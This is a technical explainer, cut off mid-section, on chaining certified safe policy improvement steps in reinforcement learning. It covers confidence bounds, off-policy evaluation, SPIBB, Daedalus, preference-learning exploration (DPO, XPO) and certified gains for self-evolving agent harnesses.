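# Chaining certified policy improvements: can repeated safe steps with fresh data add up to large capability gains?

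## What a certified improvement step guarantees, and why one step is not enough

Safe policy improvement is a branch of reinforcement learning, the field in which systems learn how to act from numerical rewards. A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions or outputs, such as how a website picks an advertisement for a visitor, how a clinic adjusts a dose, or how a language model answers a question. Safe policy improvement methods replace a working policy only when a statistical test shows, with high confidence, that the replacement is better. The test matters because a bad replacement can do damage before anyone has measured it. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, give the examples of crop management and clinical tests, where the outcome of a treatment may take years to appear and a bad update could stay in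 effect for a long time.

Chaining repeats the improvement step, so a policy that passes one test becomes the baseline for the next, which uses newly collected data. If each small step carries a guarantee, many of them might take a system far beyond its starting point without any single large, risky change. Whether this works depends first on what one step guarantees.

### The terms of the guarantee

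A system in use goes through episodes, such as a course of treatment, a visit to a website or a conversation. An episode's return is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for a little less. A policy's expected return is its average return over all the episodes it could meet. For a language model that answers single questions, an episode is one question and one answer, and the return is the answer's score. The evaluator is whatever produces the scores, such as a click counter, a benchmark, a learned reward model or a human judge.

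The policy in use before anything has changed is the original baseline, written π0. The policy in use at the start of a given round is the incumbent, and in the first round the two are the same. The proposed replacement is the candidate. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual formal requirement, which in these terms reads:

Pr( expected return of candidate ≥ expected return of incumbent − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

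A certificate is a test result showing that a candidate policy's expected score clears a stated bar. The failure probability δ is the largest allowed chance of approving a policy that misses the bar. The tolerance ε is a loss small enough to accept, so when ε is above zero, a candidate can pass without being an improvement. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) states the matching rule for deployment, which is to adopt a new policy only if one can certify that it outperforms the baseline with high probability. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "policy certificate" differently, for a bound on how far a policy falls short of the best possible one. The certificates that matter here show only which of two policies is better, not how close either is to the best possible.

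### One step, from data to decision

The standard procedure comes from Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*. It runs as follows.

1. Collect episodes with the incumbent, and record how likely it was to choose each action it took.
2. Divide the episodes into a training part and a test part. Thomas and colleagues put one fifth into training and four fifths into the test.
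3. Search the training part for a single candidate. Any learning method will do, but their own search favours policies that it predicts will pass the coming test.
4. Compute, from the test part alone, a lower confidence bound on the candidate's expected return. This is a number that exceeds the true value with probability at most δ.
5. If the bound reaches the bar, adopt the candidate. If it does not, keep the incumbent. The algorithm then returns "No Solution Found".

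The division in the second item is needed because testing several candidates on the same data raises the chance of error. Suppose a team tests two candidates and adopts whichever passes. Each test errs with probability at most δ, but the team errs if either test does, so its error rate can reach 2δ. A real search tries far more than two policies. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in language models and molecular design, where picking the most ambitious candidate that still looks safe favours candidates whose risk has been underestimated.

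A stricter test can cover several candidates at once. *StepCOPS* (2026), a certification method for choosing among language-model policies, does this with a standard correction for multiple tests. The candidates must stay frozen, and the data used to propose a threshold must be separate from the data used to certify it. The method abstains when the sample is small or the list of candidates is long. Its guarantee covers only the score from the automatic jury that grades the answers. Any certificate is limited in this way to its evaluator's score.

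A failure probability δ of 5% means that a candidate below the bar passes at most 5% of the time. If a team proposes mostly poor candidates, the share of its adopted policies that are good can still be far below 95%. For example, if 90 out of 100 candidates bring no gain, up to 4.5 of those may pass on average. If half of the 10 good ones also pass, nearly half of all the certificates could be wrong. This is a worst case, because most tests err less often than δ allows.

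The guarantee also assumes that the future resembles the past. Thomas and colleagues state that if the environment drifts, as customers' habits do, the probabilities are only approximate.

### How large a gain the test can detect

The simplest case is one where both policies can answer the same n test questions. For each question, subtract the incumbent's score from the candidate's. If scores run from 0 to 1, each difference lies between −1 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to stray from its true mean, and here it gives, with probability at least 1 − δ:

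true mean gain ≥ observed mean gain − √( 2·log(1/δ) / n )

The logarithm is the natural one. To earn a certificate of any improvement at all, the observed gain has to exceed the square-root term. With δ = 0.05, and scores on a 100-point scale, that means:

| Test questions (n) | Observed gain needed |
|---|---|
| 200 | 17.3 points |
| 2,000 | 5.5 points |
| 20,000 | 1.7 points |
| 60,000 | 1.0 point |

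Halving the bar takes four times the data. Tightening δ has a smaller effect. At n = 2,000, going from 5% to 0.5% raises the bar from 5.5 points to 7.3. The certified gain is also smaller than the observed one. At δ = 5%, a candidate that scores 8 points better on 2,000 questions is certified for a gain of 2.5 points. A candidate whose true gain is exactly 5.5 points will fail the test about half the time because of chance in which questions are drawn.

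Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it uses only the range of the differences. Bounds that also use their observed spread can be tighter, but they still need large tests to certify small improvements. If the differences had a standard deviation of 20 points, Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein bound would set the bar at about 2.1 points for n = 2,000 and 12.5 points for n = 200.

### Scoring a policy without running it

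The paired test requires running the candidate policy. That is safe enough when a language model is answering test questions, but a dosing rule should be tested before it sets doses for patients. Off-policy evaluation avoids this problem by estimating a new policy's score from data collected under an old policy.

Its basic tool is importance sampling. Suppose the incumbent gives answer A 20% of the time and answer B 80%, while the candidate would give A 60% of the time and B 40%. Each recorded A then gets a weight of 3 (60/20), and each recorded B a weight of 0.5 (40/80). The weighted average of the recorded scores is an unbiased estimate of what the candidate would have scored. The calculation needs only the probabilities that the two policies give to each answer, which can be computed for a language model. It doesn't need a model of how the world responds to A or B, because the records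 already contain those responses.

Over an episode of many actions, the weight is the product of the ratios at every action. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, a review of the theory, Jiang and Xie (2025) show that if the ratio can be as large as C at each of H actions, the weight can be as large as C^H, and the error of the estimate grows with the square root of C^H/n. They call this the curse of horizon. For example, if the incumbent flips a fair coin between two actions and the candidate always takes the first, only about one recorded episode in a million matches the candidate over 20 actions. That episode gets a weight of about a million, and all the others get zero. Keeping the ratio near 1 limits the weights. If the ratio is at most 1.05 per action, the weight over 20 actions stays below 2.7, but the candidate then has to be nearly a copy of the incumbent.

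*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), a companion to the paper that introduced the certified step, shows how loose the lower bound can be on Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley. With 100,000 recorded episodes, the candidate policy's estimated return was 0.191 on a scale from 0 to 1, but Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of −5,831,000 because a single weighted return could in principle run into the billions. The paper's remedy was to cap every weighted return at a ceiling chosen using a separate twentieth of the data. Capping can only lower the average, so the resulting lower bound of 0.154 is still valid.

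The whole step works with that bound, at least on small problems. In the Mountain Car experiments of Thomas and colleagues, at δ = 0.05, the method never changed the policy when it had 50 episodes. It found certified improvements with 900 episodes, or with 400 when the search used cross-validation to avoid overfitting. With 5,000 episodes, it reached an optimal policy in a single step. One step is therefore sometimes enough, but reweighting can reach the best policy only if the first policy at least occasionally tries everything the best one does.

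### Coverage, and what pessimism can promise

Coverage is the extent to which the data contain the situations and actions that a candidate policy would produce. If the incumbent never takes an action, the data contain no record of it to reweight. When returns cannot be negative, importance sampling then counts the missing part as zero and underestimates the candidate's value. The certificate stays valid, but the estimate omits any advantage that comes from actions missing from the data.

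Running the candidate on test questions removes part of this limit, because its own answers supply the missing records. The test questions still have to resemble the questions the system will get in use. Coverage still matters just as much in the search for a candidate, because the search has to learn from whatever data exist.

Coverage of whole episodes is a strict requirement. In the coin-flipping example, the incumbent's data contain plenty of both actions, and only the exact sequence of 20 is rare. Methods that estimate the value of each action in each state (the situation in which the system acts) need the data to cover only the pairs of state and action. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), early analyses required the data to cover the pairs that any admissible policy could reach. Later work needs coverage only of the pairs that the target policy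 visits, because it uses pessimism, which means lowering the estimated value of whatever the data cover poorly.

Jiang and Xie explain why pessimism helps in the simplest case, a choice between options with unknown average rewards. Suppose a team has tried option 1 a thousand times with an average of 0.60, and option 2 four times with an average of 0.90. Hoeffding's lower bounds, at 95% confidence each, are 0.56 for option 1 and 0.29 for option 2. A pessimist chooses the option with the highest lower bound, so picks option 1. If all the lower bounds hold, the pessimist's loss against any rival option is at most the gap between that rival's true value and its lower bound. This gap is small for a well-sampled rival, but for option 2 it could be 0.6 or more. If option 2 is in fact worth 0.90, the pessimist has missed a large gain even though the guarantee holds.

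The same holds for whole policies. A pessimistic method is guaranteed to perform nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, and this guarantee weakens as coverage does. Language models are commonly trained on human preferences, by fitting a reward to people's choices between outputs. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) derives a guarantee for learning from such comparisons, and it too depends on how well the data cover the benchmark policy. The theory offers little assurance about a way of answering that is absent from the compared outputs, even if people would have strongly preferred it.

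Some methods make this limit an adjustable parameter. Prinster and colleagues cap the ratio of the new policy's probability for an output to the safe policy's. With a cap near zero, the system behaves almost exactly like the safe policy, and with a very high cap it behaves like the optimised one. They use data from the safe policy to determine how high the cap can go while keeping the expected rate of violations, such as false medical claims, within the user's tolerance. Their guarantee covers violations, not improvement, but the cap gives a numerical limit on how far one step can move from the safe policy.

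### Baseline bootstrapping as an example

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) applies the caution directly to the policy. Laroche and colleagues count how often each state-action pair occurs in the data and set a threshold. For pairs below the threshold, the new policy copies the baseline's probabilities, and it optimises only over the rest. Suppose that in some state the baseline takes three actions with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the data contain 120, 60 and 3 examples of them, and the threshold is 20. The third action keeps its probability of 0.1, and the remaining 0.9 goes entirely to whichever of the first two has the higher estimated value.

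They tested SPIBB on a 5 × 5 grid in which the baseline scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. They drew a dataset, trained a policy and measured it 100,000 times, then looked at the average and the worst 1% of the results. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved on the baseline on average but fairly often learned a catastrophic policy, even from large datasets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that the data held only one or two examples of them, and a lucky outcome could make such an action look better than it was. SPIBB stayed safe, except that it was slightly unsafe with low thresholds on datasets of only ten episodes. In a simulated helicopter task with neural networks, the ordinary method produced policies significantly worse than the baseline. The SPIBB version improved on the baseline on average, and with a threshold of 8 or more it did so even in the worst 10% of runs.

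The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. It allows a slack that shrinks only with the square root of the threshold. For the grid's 25 states and 4 actions, with a discount factor of 0.95, a δ of 0.05 and a threshold of 20, the slack exceeds 100, though no return in the task can exceed 1. At such thresholds the theorem rules out nothing, so the case for safety rests on the experiments. Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, also judge the SPIBB guarantees not tight in practice. It seems sounder to put a SPIBB policy through a held-out test, as a team can with any other candidate.

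Sharma and colleagues' method changes behaviour only in states where some frequently observed action looks at least as good as the baseline, and follows the baseline everywhere else. They also describe a case where pessimism leads to the wrong choice. An action appears often in the data and leads to many different good states, each of which appears rarely. A method that penalises every rare state will reject the action, even though the data contain enough examples of it to show that it is the better choice.

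### After the first adoption

More computation does not remove the limit if the dataset stays fixed. In the SPIBB example, the action with 3 examples keeps its probability of 0.1 however long the optimiser runs. Only more data can change that. The adopted policy will produce different data from its predecessor because it visits different states.

If the adopted policy collects new data and the step is repeated, the result depends partly on which bar the next candidate has to clear. "Safe improvement" can mean either that no adopted policy is worse than π0 or that each adopted policy is better than the last. Suppose π0 scores 50 and the first adopted policy scores 70. A second candidate that scores 55 meets the first guarantee but loses most of the gain. Daedalus, the repeated version of the step by Thomas and colleagues, keeps the bar at an estimate of π0's performance and lets the user raise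 it. That suits an owner whose main worry is ending up worse off than before. A chain meant to keep improving needs the second guarantee, so each round requires a new comparison with the current policy.

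## How new data let each round reach further

Once a new policy is adopted, the next round can search data from that policy for a candidate that the first dataset could not have supported. Daedalus, an iterative algorithm by Thomas and colleagues, is an early and fully specified example of such a chain.

### Daedalus, line by line

1. Start a list of policies that count as safe. At first it contains only π0, and the training and test sets are both empty.
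2. Estimate from the training data how well each policy on the list performs, and pick the one with the highest estimate. This is the incumbent.
3. Run the incumbent for a fixed number of episodes and add them to the two sets, again one fifth to training and the rest to the test.
4. Search the training set for a single candidate, and compute a lower confidence bound on its return from the test set.
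5. If the bound reaches the bar, and the training data also rank the candidate above every policy on the list, add it to the list and empty the test set.
6. Go back to line 2.

The algorithm never empties the training set, so each search can use data from every round so far. It also keeps the test set after a rejection, so that set grows until a candidate passes. After an adoption, the old test episodes no longer count as fresh, because they influenced which policy collects the next data and, through those data, the next candidate.

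In line 5, the candidate is certified only to meet the performance threshold. Its ranking against the other policies on the list is an estimate with no confidence level. When the threshold stays at π0's performance, as in the paper's three experiments, a new policy is therefore probably better than the current one but certified only against π0. The user may raise the threshold each round. The failure probability δ applies to each round separately, and Thomas's doctoral thesis, *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), corrects the total failure probability that the paper gave for several rounds.

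The search in line 4 can also limit how far a candidate moves from π0. One version searches only blends of π0 with another policy and uses cross-validation to choose how much of each policy to use. With an equal blend, an action that π0 takes 40% of the time can end up being taken between 20% and 70% of the time. The experiments used this limit only until the first new policy was adopted. After that, there was enough data that overfitting was less of a concern, and candidates could move as far as the test allowed.

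### The three experiments

Thomas and colleagues ran the repeated algorithm on three tasks. The first was a 4 × 4 grid, where the policy loses one point per step and has to get from the top left corner to the bottom right within ten steps. They wrote the starting policy by hand and left room for improvement. The second task was Mountain Car. The third used data from a Fortune 20 company, and the policy chose which advertisement to show each website visitor. The bar was an estimate of the starting policy's performance, and δ was 5%.

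| Task | Episodes per round | Repetitions of the experiment | Simulated episodes used to measure each policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 100 | 100 | 100,000 |
| Mountain Car | 50 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Digital marketing | 50, rising to 500 | 10 | 20,000 |

The experiments compared three ways of computing the lower bound. The first, a concentration inequality, makes no false assumptions but is very conservative. The second, Student's t-test, treats the average as normally distributed. The third, a bootstrap, resamples the data 2,000 times to estimate how much the average could vary. The last two are approximate, so their error rate can exceed δ. The bootstrap found improvements with as few as 50 episodes, while the concentration inequality was the slowest on every task.

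On Mountain Car, with 200 episodes and either approximate bound, a single batch step reached an average return of about 0.6, while the repeated version reached between 0.7 and 0.86. Thomas reports the same pattern on the grid with 700 episodes. In his thesis, he also reran the marketing task with 25,000 episodes per round, roughly a week of data for a small company, and again found significantly better policies.

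The Mountain Car comparison is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of better data. With 50 episodes per round, the repeated version had four chances to pass a test by the 200th episode, compared with one for the batch step. A failed batch test returns the starting policy, which lowers the batch average. The plotted runs also used a variant called Daedalus2, which keeps old test data and so gives up part of the guarantee. On this task, repetition reduced the data needed but didn't lead to a better final policy, since a single step with 5,000 episodes also found an optimal one.

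Wrong adoptions were rare, with none on the grid or in digital marketing and a rate below 0.6% on Mountain Car. Comparing every candidate with π0 probably helped. Once the current policy is much better than π0, most candidates near it are too, so even a loose lower bound on their performance will exceed π0's. A chain that had to beat its latest policy each time would face a harder test in each round, and these experiments don't measure how fast it would improve.

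Hu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability*, raised the return that a new policy had to beat as the car improved. Their simulated car adopts a new driving policy only when a bootstrap lower bound on its return, at 90% confidence, exceeds the estimated return of the current policy. Each round collects 39 episodes, 13 for training and 26 for the test, and the car discards both sets when it adopts a new policy. The two training emergencies were a truck cutting into the car's lane from 15 metres ahead and a vehicle braking hard 10 metres ahead. The car collided with the truck at the start of training. After about 18,000 simulation steps it avoided the truck but swerved, and after nearly 200,000 it changed lanes smoothly.

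Hu and colleagues also trained a car with proximal policy optimisation, a standard method that adopts its updates without a test. The tested chain ended with a return 44.7% higher than this method's in the first emergency and 108.2% higher in the second, and its learning curves rose steadily while the other method's fluctuated. So a chain with a rising bar can make progress, at least in simulation. Its guarantee is weaker than the stated 90%, however, because the bar is estimated from a small test set and the test doesn't account for the error in that estimate.

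### Ten small moves in place of one large one

Thomas and colleagues attribute the advantage of repetition to where the data come from. As the policy improves, it produces episodes from better regions of policy space. Because of the importance weights, those episodes give tighter lower bounds for policies that are better still.

Suppose an episode has ten actions, and π0 makes the right choice with probability 0.5 each time. A candidate that always chooses correctly doubles the probability of each right action, so an episode with ten right choices has a weight of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Every other episode has a weight of zero. Only about two of 2,000 recorded episodes would have a nonzero weight.

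Now divide the change into ten moves, each of which multiplies the probability of the right action by 1.072, the tenth root of 2. In each round the largest weight is 1.072¹⁰, which is 2. If the system adopts every intermediate policy and collects 2,000 new episodes with it, the perfect sequence soon stops being rare:

| Rounds completed | Chance of the right choice at each action | Episodes out of 2,000 with all ten right |
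|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 31 |
| 6 | 0.76 | 125 |
| 8 | 0.87 | 500 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 2,000 |

Effective sample size, a common measure of how useful reweighted data are, is the number of episodes divided by the average squared weight. It is about 2 for the single large move, compared with about 1,900 for the small move in the first round and 1,000 for the one in the last. The single move would need about a million episodes to reach an effective sample size of 1,000, while the ten rounds use 20,000 in total.

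The saving depends on every intermediate policy passing its own test. If each right choice earns a tenth of the maximum score, the first move gains 3.6 points on a 100-point scale and the last gains 6.7. With 2,000 test episodes and δ at 5%, a candidate must show an observed gain of about 0.5 points in the first round and 3.4 in the last to pass a t-test against the incumbent, so each of these moves would usually pass.

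But if the episode earns nothing unless all ten choices are right, the first move raises the expected score only from about 0.1 points to 0.2. Certifying a gain that small with Hoeffding's inequality would take roughly 1.6 million test episodes. The search can also fail, because about one in seven sets of 2,000 episodes contains no success, and then nothing in the data favours the right actions. The policy that gets all ten right is equally good in both cases, but the cases differ in whether scores rise enough along the way to measure.

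Small moves of this kind also can't make the policy take an action that π0 gives zero probability, because multiplying zero by 1.072 gives zero in every round.

### When a cautious policy keeps collecting the same data

New episodes extend coverage only if they contain something the old ones lacked. In the SPIBB example from the first section they do, because the new policy still takes the third action, which has only 3 recorded examples, 10% of the time. If it visits the same state another 183 times, it will take the action about 18 times, bringing the count to about 21, above the threshold of 20. The next search can then raise or lower the action's probability. A stricter method that never took the poorly known action would leave the count at 3 however many rounds followed, so it would learn nothing more about that action.

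The safety test adds its own bias. Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018), in *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement*, point out that data from one policy give precise estimates for similar policies and noisy estimates for different ones. Of two equally good candidates, the one more similar to the current policy is therefore more likely to pass. If it passes, it collects the next dataset, which again favours policies similar to it. The chain can stay within a group of similar policies even though each decision is sound.

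Their remedy is to run several policies at once, all of which have passed the test but behave differently, and to divide the episodes equally among them. The ideal division depends on which candidates the next search will propose, which nobody knows in advance. Cohen and colleagues prove that an equal division minimizes the greatest possible distance from that ideal, which is 2n − 2n/m for n episodes and m policies. With 1,000 episodes and five policies, the greatest distance is 1,600, compared with 2,000 if one policy gets all the episodes. The proof is about making the estimates for different candidates similarly precise, and it assumes that diverse safe policies are already available.

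Cohen and colleagues checked whether such policies exist by enumerating the policies for a 4 × 4 grid with an added diagonal move. They varied the action in nine of the states, with five actions to choose from in each. Policies of nearly equal quality often chose different actions in many of those states. Policies varied less as their quality approached the optimum, so the method should help most early in a chain. They report that it combined fast improvement with safe performance on three test tasks.

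### Newly collected comparisons of answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains language models on preferences. The model produces two answers to a prompt, and a person or another model picks the better one. The usual theory assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which each answer has a hidden reward and the gap between the two rewards determines how often judges prefer the answer with the higher reward. With a gap of 1, they prefer it 73% of the time.

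Training then looks for the policy that maximises

expected reward − β · KL(policy, π0)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from those of π0, and β sets the price of moving. The best policy under this objective takes π0's probability for each answer, multiplies it by exp(reward/β), and rescales so that the total is 1.

The size of β therefore determines how much coverage the data need. Suppose one answer has a reward 1 higher than all the others, and π0 gives it a probability of one in a million. With β = 1, its odds rise by a factor of 2.7, but the answer stays rare. With β = 0.1, its odds rise by a factor of about 22,000, and it appears about 2% of the time. With β = 0.05, it appears nearly every time. A small β allows the largest gains, but it makes the target depend on answers that π0 almost never produces.

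Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy to the comparisons without estimating the rewards separately. The original form uses a fixed set of comparisons. The online form samples two answers from the current policy, has them judged, adds the result to the data, updates the policy and repeats. Iterative DPO does the same with a large batch in each round. Online and iterative DPO collect data the way a certified chain would, but they don't certify anything.

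### Where sampling from the current policy fails

Xie, Foster and colleagues call this passive exploration in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024), because the method tries new answers only when the current policy happens to produce them. They prove that it can fail even with just two possible answers. For a small enough β, there is a π0 for which online DPO has a fixed chance of staying at least 1/8 below the best achievable objective throughout the first ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds. That is about 260 rounds with β = 0.02 and about 134,000 with β = 0.01.

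This happens because, when π0 rarely gives the better answer, both samples are almost always the worse one, and comparing an answer with itself provides no information. Each round in this result contains a single comparison, but larger batches don't avoid the problem, since the total number of comparisons still grows exponentially as β falls. According to Xie and colleagues, earlier methods with provable guarantees also explore passively, including Xiong and colleagues' 2023 iterative method for KL-constrained preference learning. Their guarantees hold only if π0 already covers the best policy well.

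Xie and colleagues propose a version called XPO that explores deliberately. Each round, it samples one answer from the current policy and one from π0. It then applies the DPO update with an extra term that lowers the probability of the answers sampled from π0, which pushes the policy towards answers that appear less often in the data. This is a form of optimism, which means acting as though uncertain options were good. Trying such an option either earns a high reward or produces data showing that the option isn't good.

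The guarantee for XPO depends on a different quantity, coverability, which is the smallest C for which a single distribution gives every answer at least 1/C of the probability that any policy under consideration gives it. The guarantee holds even if that distribution is unknown and π0 is far from it. In the two-answer problem, a fair coin gives each answer a probability of one half, so C is at most 2, even where online DPO needs exponentially many rounds. The number of comparisons XPO needs is proportional to C and to the inverse square of the remaining shortfall.

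The result requires that the class of policies contain the best one and that the probability ratios between its members and π0 be bounded. The amount of data needed also grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, which Xie and colleagues attribute to the Bradley–Terry model. Each update has to find the global optimum of an objective that may have many local optima, and they expect this to become harder as β shrinks.

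In a small experiment, they also trained an 8-billion-parameter language model for three rounds, with a separate preference model as the judge. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are benchmarks of chat answers, and GSM8K is a set of school math problems.

| Policy | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.1 | 9.4 | 73.5 |
| DPO, round 1 | 23.3 | 19.2 | 77.8 |
| DPO, round 2 | 23.7 | 20.1 | 72.1 |
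| DPO, round 3 | 27.3 | 24.9 | 72.9 |
| XPO, round 1 | 22.1 | 18.7 | 76.6 |
| XPO, round 2 | 24.7 | 23.2 | 75.5 |
| XPO, round 3 | 29.4 | 27.2 | 76.0 |

XPO finished 2 to 3 points ahead on chat, but Xie and colleagues warn that repeating a run with a different random seed can shift those results by 3 or 4 points. The evidence is clearer that repeated rounds helped even without the bonus, since plain DPO went from 9.1 to 27.3 on AlpacaEval 2. Such a chain could still be hard to certify. Plain DPO's second round gained less than one point on each chat benchmark, which would take a very large test to certify, and lost almost six points in mathematics.

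### Where it succeeds

More recent theory explains why plain repetition can work so well. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tracks how coverage changes from round to round. If the first batch is large enough, the updated policy is closer to the target than π0 was. Its answers then cover the target better, so the next batch is more informative and the next update brings the policy closer still.

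If the current policy is within a distance r of the target, measured in the policy's parameters, the coverage factor is at most e^(2r). At a distance of 3, this bound is about 400. Halving the distance lowers it to 20, and halving the distance again lowers it to 4.5. The number of comparisons needed for a given precision falls along with this bound.

With fixed data from π0, the number of comparisons needed in the worst case grows with 1/error², but with fresh batches it grows only with the logarithm of 1/error. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 takes about 10,000 times the coverage threshold with fixed data and about 5 times the threshold with fresh batches. These results hold for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in known features of the answers, and for judges who follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. In experiments on practical alignment tasks, Kim and colleagues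 also found that DPO with fresh batches beat DPO with fixed data and improved steadily from round to round.

The two theories are compatible. Kim and colleagues' fast convergence begins only once a batch exceeds the coverage threshold, which in the worst case is exponential in the starting distance. At a distance of 10, the limit on the coverage factor is about 485 million. The failure that Xie and colleagues prove occurs when π0 is so unlikely to produce the better answer that no realistic first batch contains it. How much exploration a chain needs therefore depends mostly on its first round. Repeated sampling quickly amplifies better answers that π0 sometimes produces, but answers it practically never produces have to come from another source.

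Kim and colleagues describe one such source. Before training, an experimental-design calculation chooses which answers to compare, so that the comparisons give information about every direction in which answers can differ. Two rounds are then enough, however poorly π0 covers the target. The calculation requires the features that distinguish the answers, which the theory assumes are known.

In both analyses, π0 and β fix the target before the first round. A chain could instead measure the KL penalty from each new incumbent. If an answer has a reward advantage of 1, each round with β = 1 and perfect learning would then multiply its odds by about 2.7. Ten rounds would multiply them by about 22,000, the same as a single round with β = 0.1. This is the preference-learning version of the ten small moves, and it has the same weakness with rare answers. An answer that starts with a probability of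 one in a million would still be below three in a million after the first round, so the early batches will probably not contain it. The policy can raise that answer's probability only if what it learns from other answers carries over.

### Combining exploration with certificates

An exploring policy may score worse than its predecessor because some of the uncertain answers it tries will be bad. XPO's guarantee covers the best policy from all the rounds, which a team can identify with validation data, but does not ensure that each round improves on the last. Requiring every policy to pass a test before it collects any data would block much of the exploration that XPO relies on.

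With a language model, a team can often have the exploring policy write answers that only the judges see, while the current certified policy continues to serve users. The team can then run as many exploratory rounds as it likes and apply the certificate only when it wants to replace the policy in use. Exploring this way mainly takes computation and the judges' time.

A dosing policy has no such separation, because the only way to collect data on a new dose is to give it to someone. Cohen and colleagues suggest running several certified policies side by side, which can add variety, but only within the range the tests allow. Another option is to use an exploratory policy in a small share of episodes. On a 100-point scale, using one in 2% of episodes lowers the average return by at most 2 points, but the entire loss falls on the patients in those episodes.

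## How the gains add up, and where the climb stops

New data and some exploration can keep supplying a chain with better candidate policies. The chain's total gain depends on how the gains from separate rounds combine and on what eventually stops further adoptions.

### Adding up certified gains

In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that certified gains add up. They study software agents made of a fixed language model and a harness, meaning the prompts, code, tools and control logic around the model. After failing some tasks, the agent proposes a change to its own harness, and the changed agent replaces the old one only if it passes a test on separate tasks. An agent's score is its expected reward over all user tasks, from 0 to 1.

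Each adoption comes with a certified gain, which is a lower bound on how much the candidate improves on the incumbent. If the error bounds hold in every round, then

final score − starting score ≥ sum of the certified gains of the adopted rounds

Each round starts from the policy left by the previous round, so the total change is the sum of the changes in each round. A rejected candidate changes nothing, and an adopted one adds at least its certified gain. For example, suppose a chain starts at 50 points and runs for four rounds, adopting candidates with certified gains of 3, 2 and 4 points and rejecting one. The final score is then at least 59. If each round's failure probability is 1%, this holds with at least 96% probability.

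Each adopted policy affects the next dataset and the next candidate, so the rounds are not independent. Even so, the chance of at least one error across all rounds is at most the sum of the separate chances. Every round still needs a test on fresh data, so Cai and colleagues collect new task records after each adoption. These records also show where the new agent fails, rather than where its predecessor did.

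The result also assumes that the tasks and the reward stay the same. If the mix of tasks changes between rounds, Cai and colleagues subtract the total variation distance between the old and new mixes from the guaranteed gain, even in rounds where no new policy is adopted. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two mixes assign to any set of tasks. If the mix shifted by 0.01 per round and certified gains were 0.008 per round, the result would not guarantee any overall gain. The subtraction assumes the worst case, in which every shift moves work towards tasks that the agent does badly.

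### What ten rounds cost

The first section's paired test, based on Hoeffding's inequality, can show how the cost of testing grows along a chain. To pass reliably, a candidate needs a true gain some way above the bar. With δ = 0.05, a candidate with a true gain of μ passes at least 90% of the time if

μ ≥ √( 2·log(20) / n ) + √( 2·log(10) / n )

The first term is the bar, and the second allows for a 10% chance of rejecting a good candidate. Solving for n gives a sufficient sample size of about 21/μ².

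Suppose a system starts at 0.40, and in each round the candidate closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 1. After ten rounds the system reaches about 0.94.

| Round | Score before the round | True gain | Test samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.120 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.096 | 2,300 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.061 | 5,600 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.039 | 13,600 |
| 8 | 0.87 | 0.025 | 33,300 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.016 | 81,000 |

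Each test is about 1.56 times as large as the one before. The ten tests use about 223,000 samples in total, and the last one accounts for more than a third of them. Another nine rounds would bring the system to 0.99, but the nineteenth test would need about 4.5 million samples.

The certificates also understate the progress. With tests of this size, the error allowance takes up about half of each true gain, so the ten certified gains add up to only about 0.25. That guarantees a final score of 0.65, when the true score is 0.94. A single paired comparison between the final policy and π0, on 81,000 new questions, would certify a gain of about 0.53. A team should therefore measure the total gain by comparing the final policy with π0 directly, and use the certificates for each step mainly to avoid adopting a worse policy.

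A sample size of 21/μ² is enough for any scores between 0 and 1, but a better test often needs far fewer samples. Suppose each answer is either right or wrong, and the tenth candidate corrects 1.6% of the answers without spoiling any. A sign test uses only the questions where the two policies differ. If the candidate were no better than the incumbent, the chance of five differences all favouring it would be at most 1 in 32, or about 3%. About 500 questions give a 90% chance of at least five such differences. For candidates like this, the number of questions needed grows as 1/μ rather than 1/μ².

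This saving shrinks when a candidate also makes some correct answers wrong. If it corrects 3.6% of the answers and spoils 2%, the net gain is still 1.6 points, but a t-test would need about 1,800 questions.

### A ceiling created by the test

Cai and colleagues handle such damage with a rule they call Two-Gate, which divides user tasks by how the incumbent performs on them. A task counts as failed if a separate detector marks the incumbent's output as a failure, and as retained otherwise. Because outputs vary from run to run, the same task can count partly as failed and partly as retained.

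A candidate has to pass two gates:

1. Its improvement on the failed tasks must contribute at least a fixed amount to the overall score.
2. Its average change on the retained tasks, whether up or down, must not exceed a cap, written d here.

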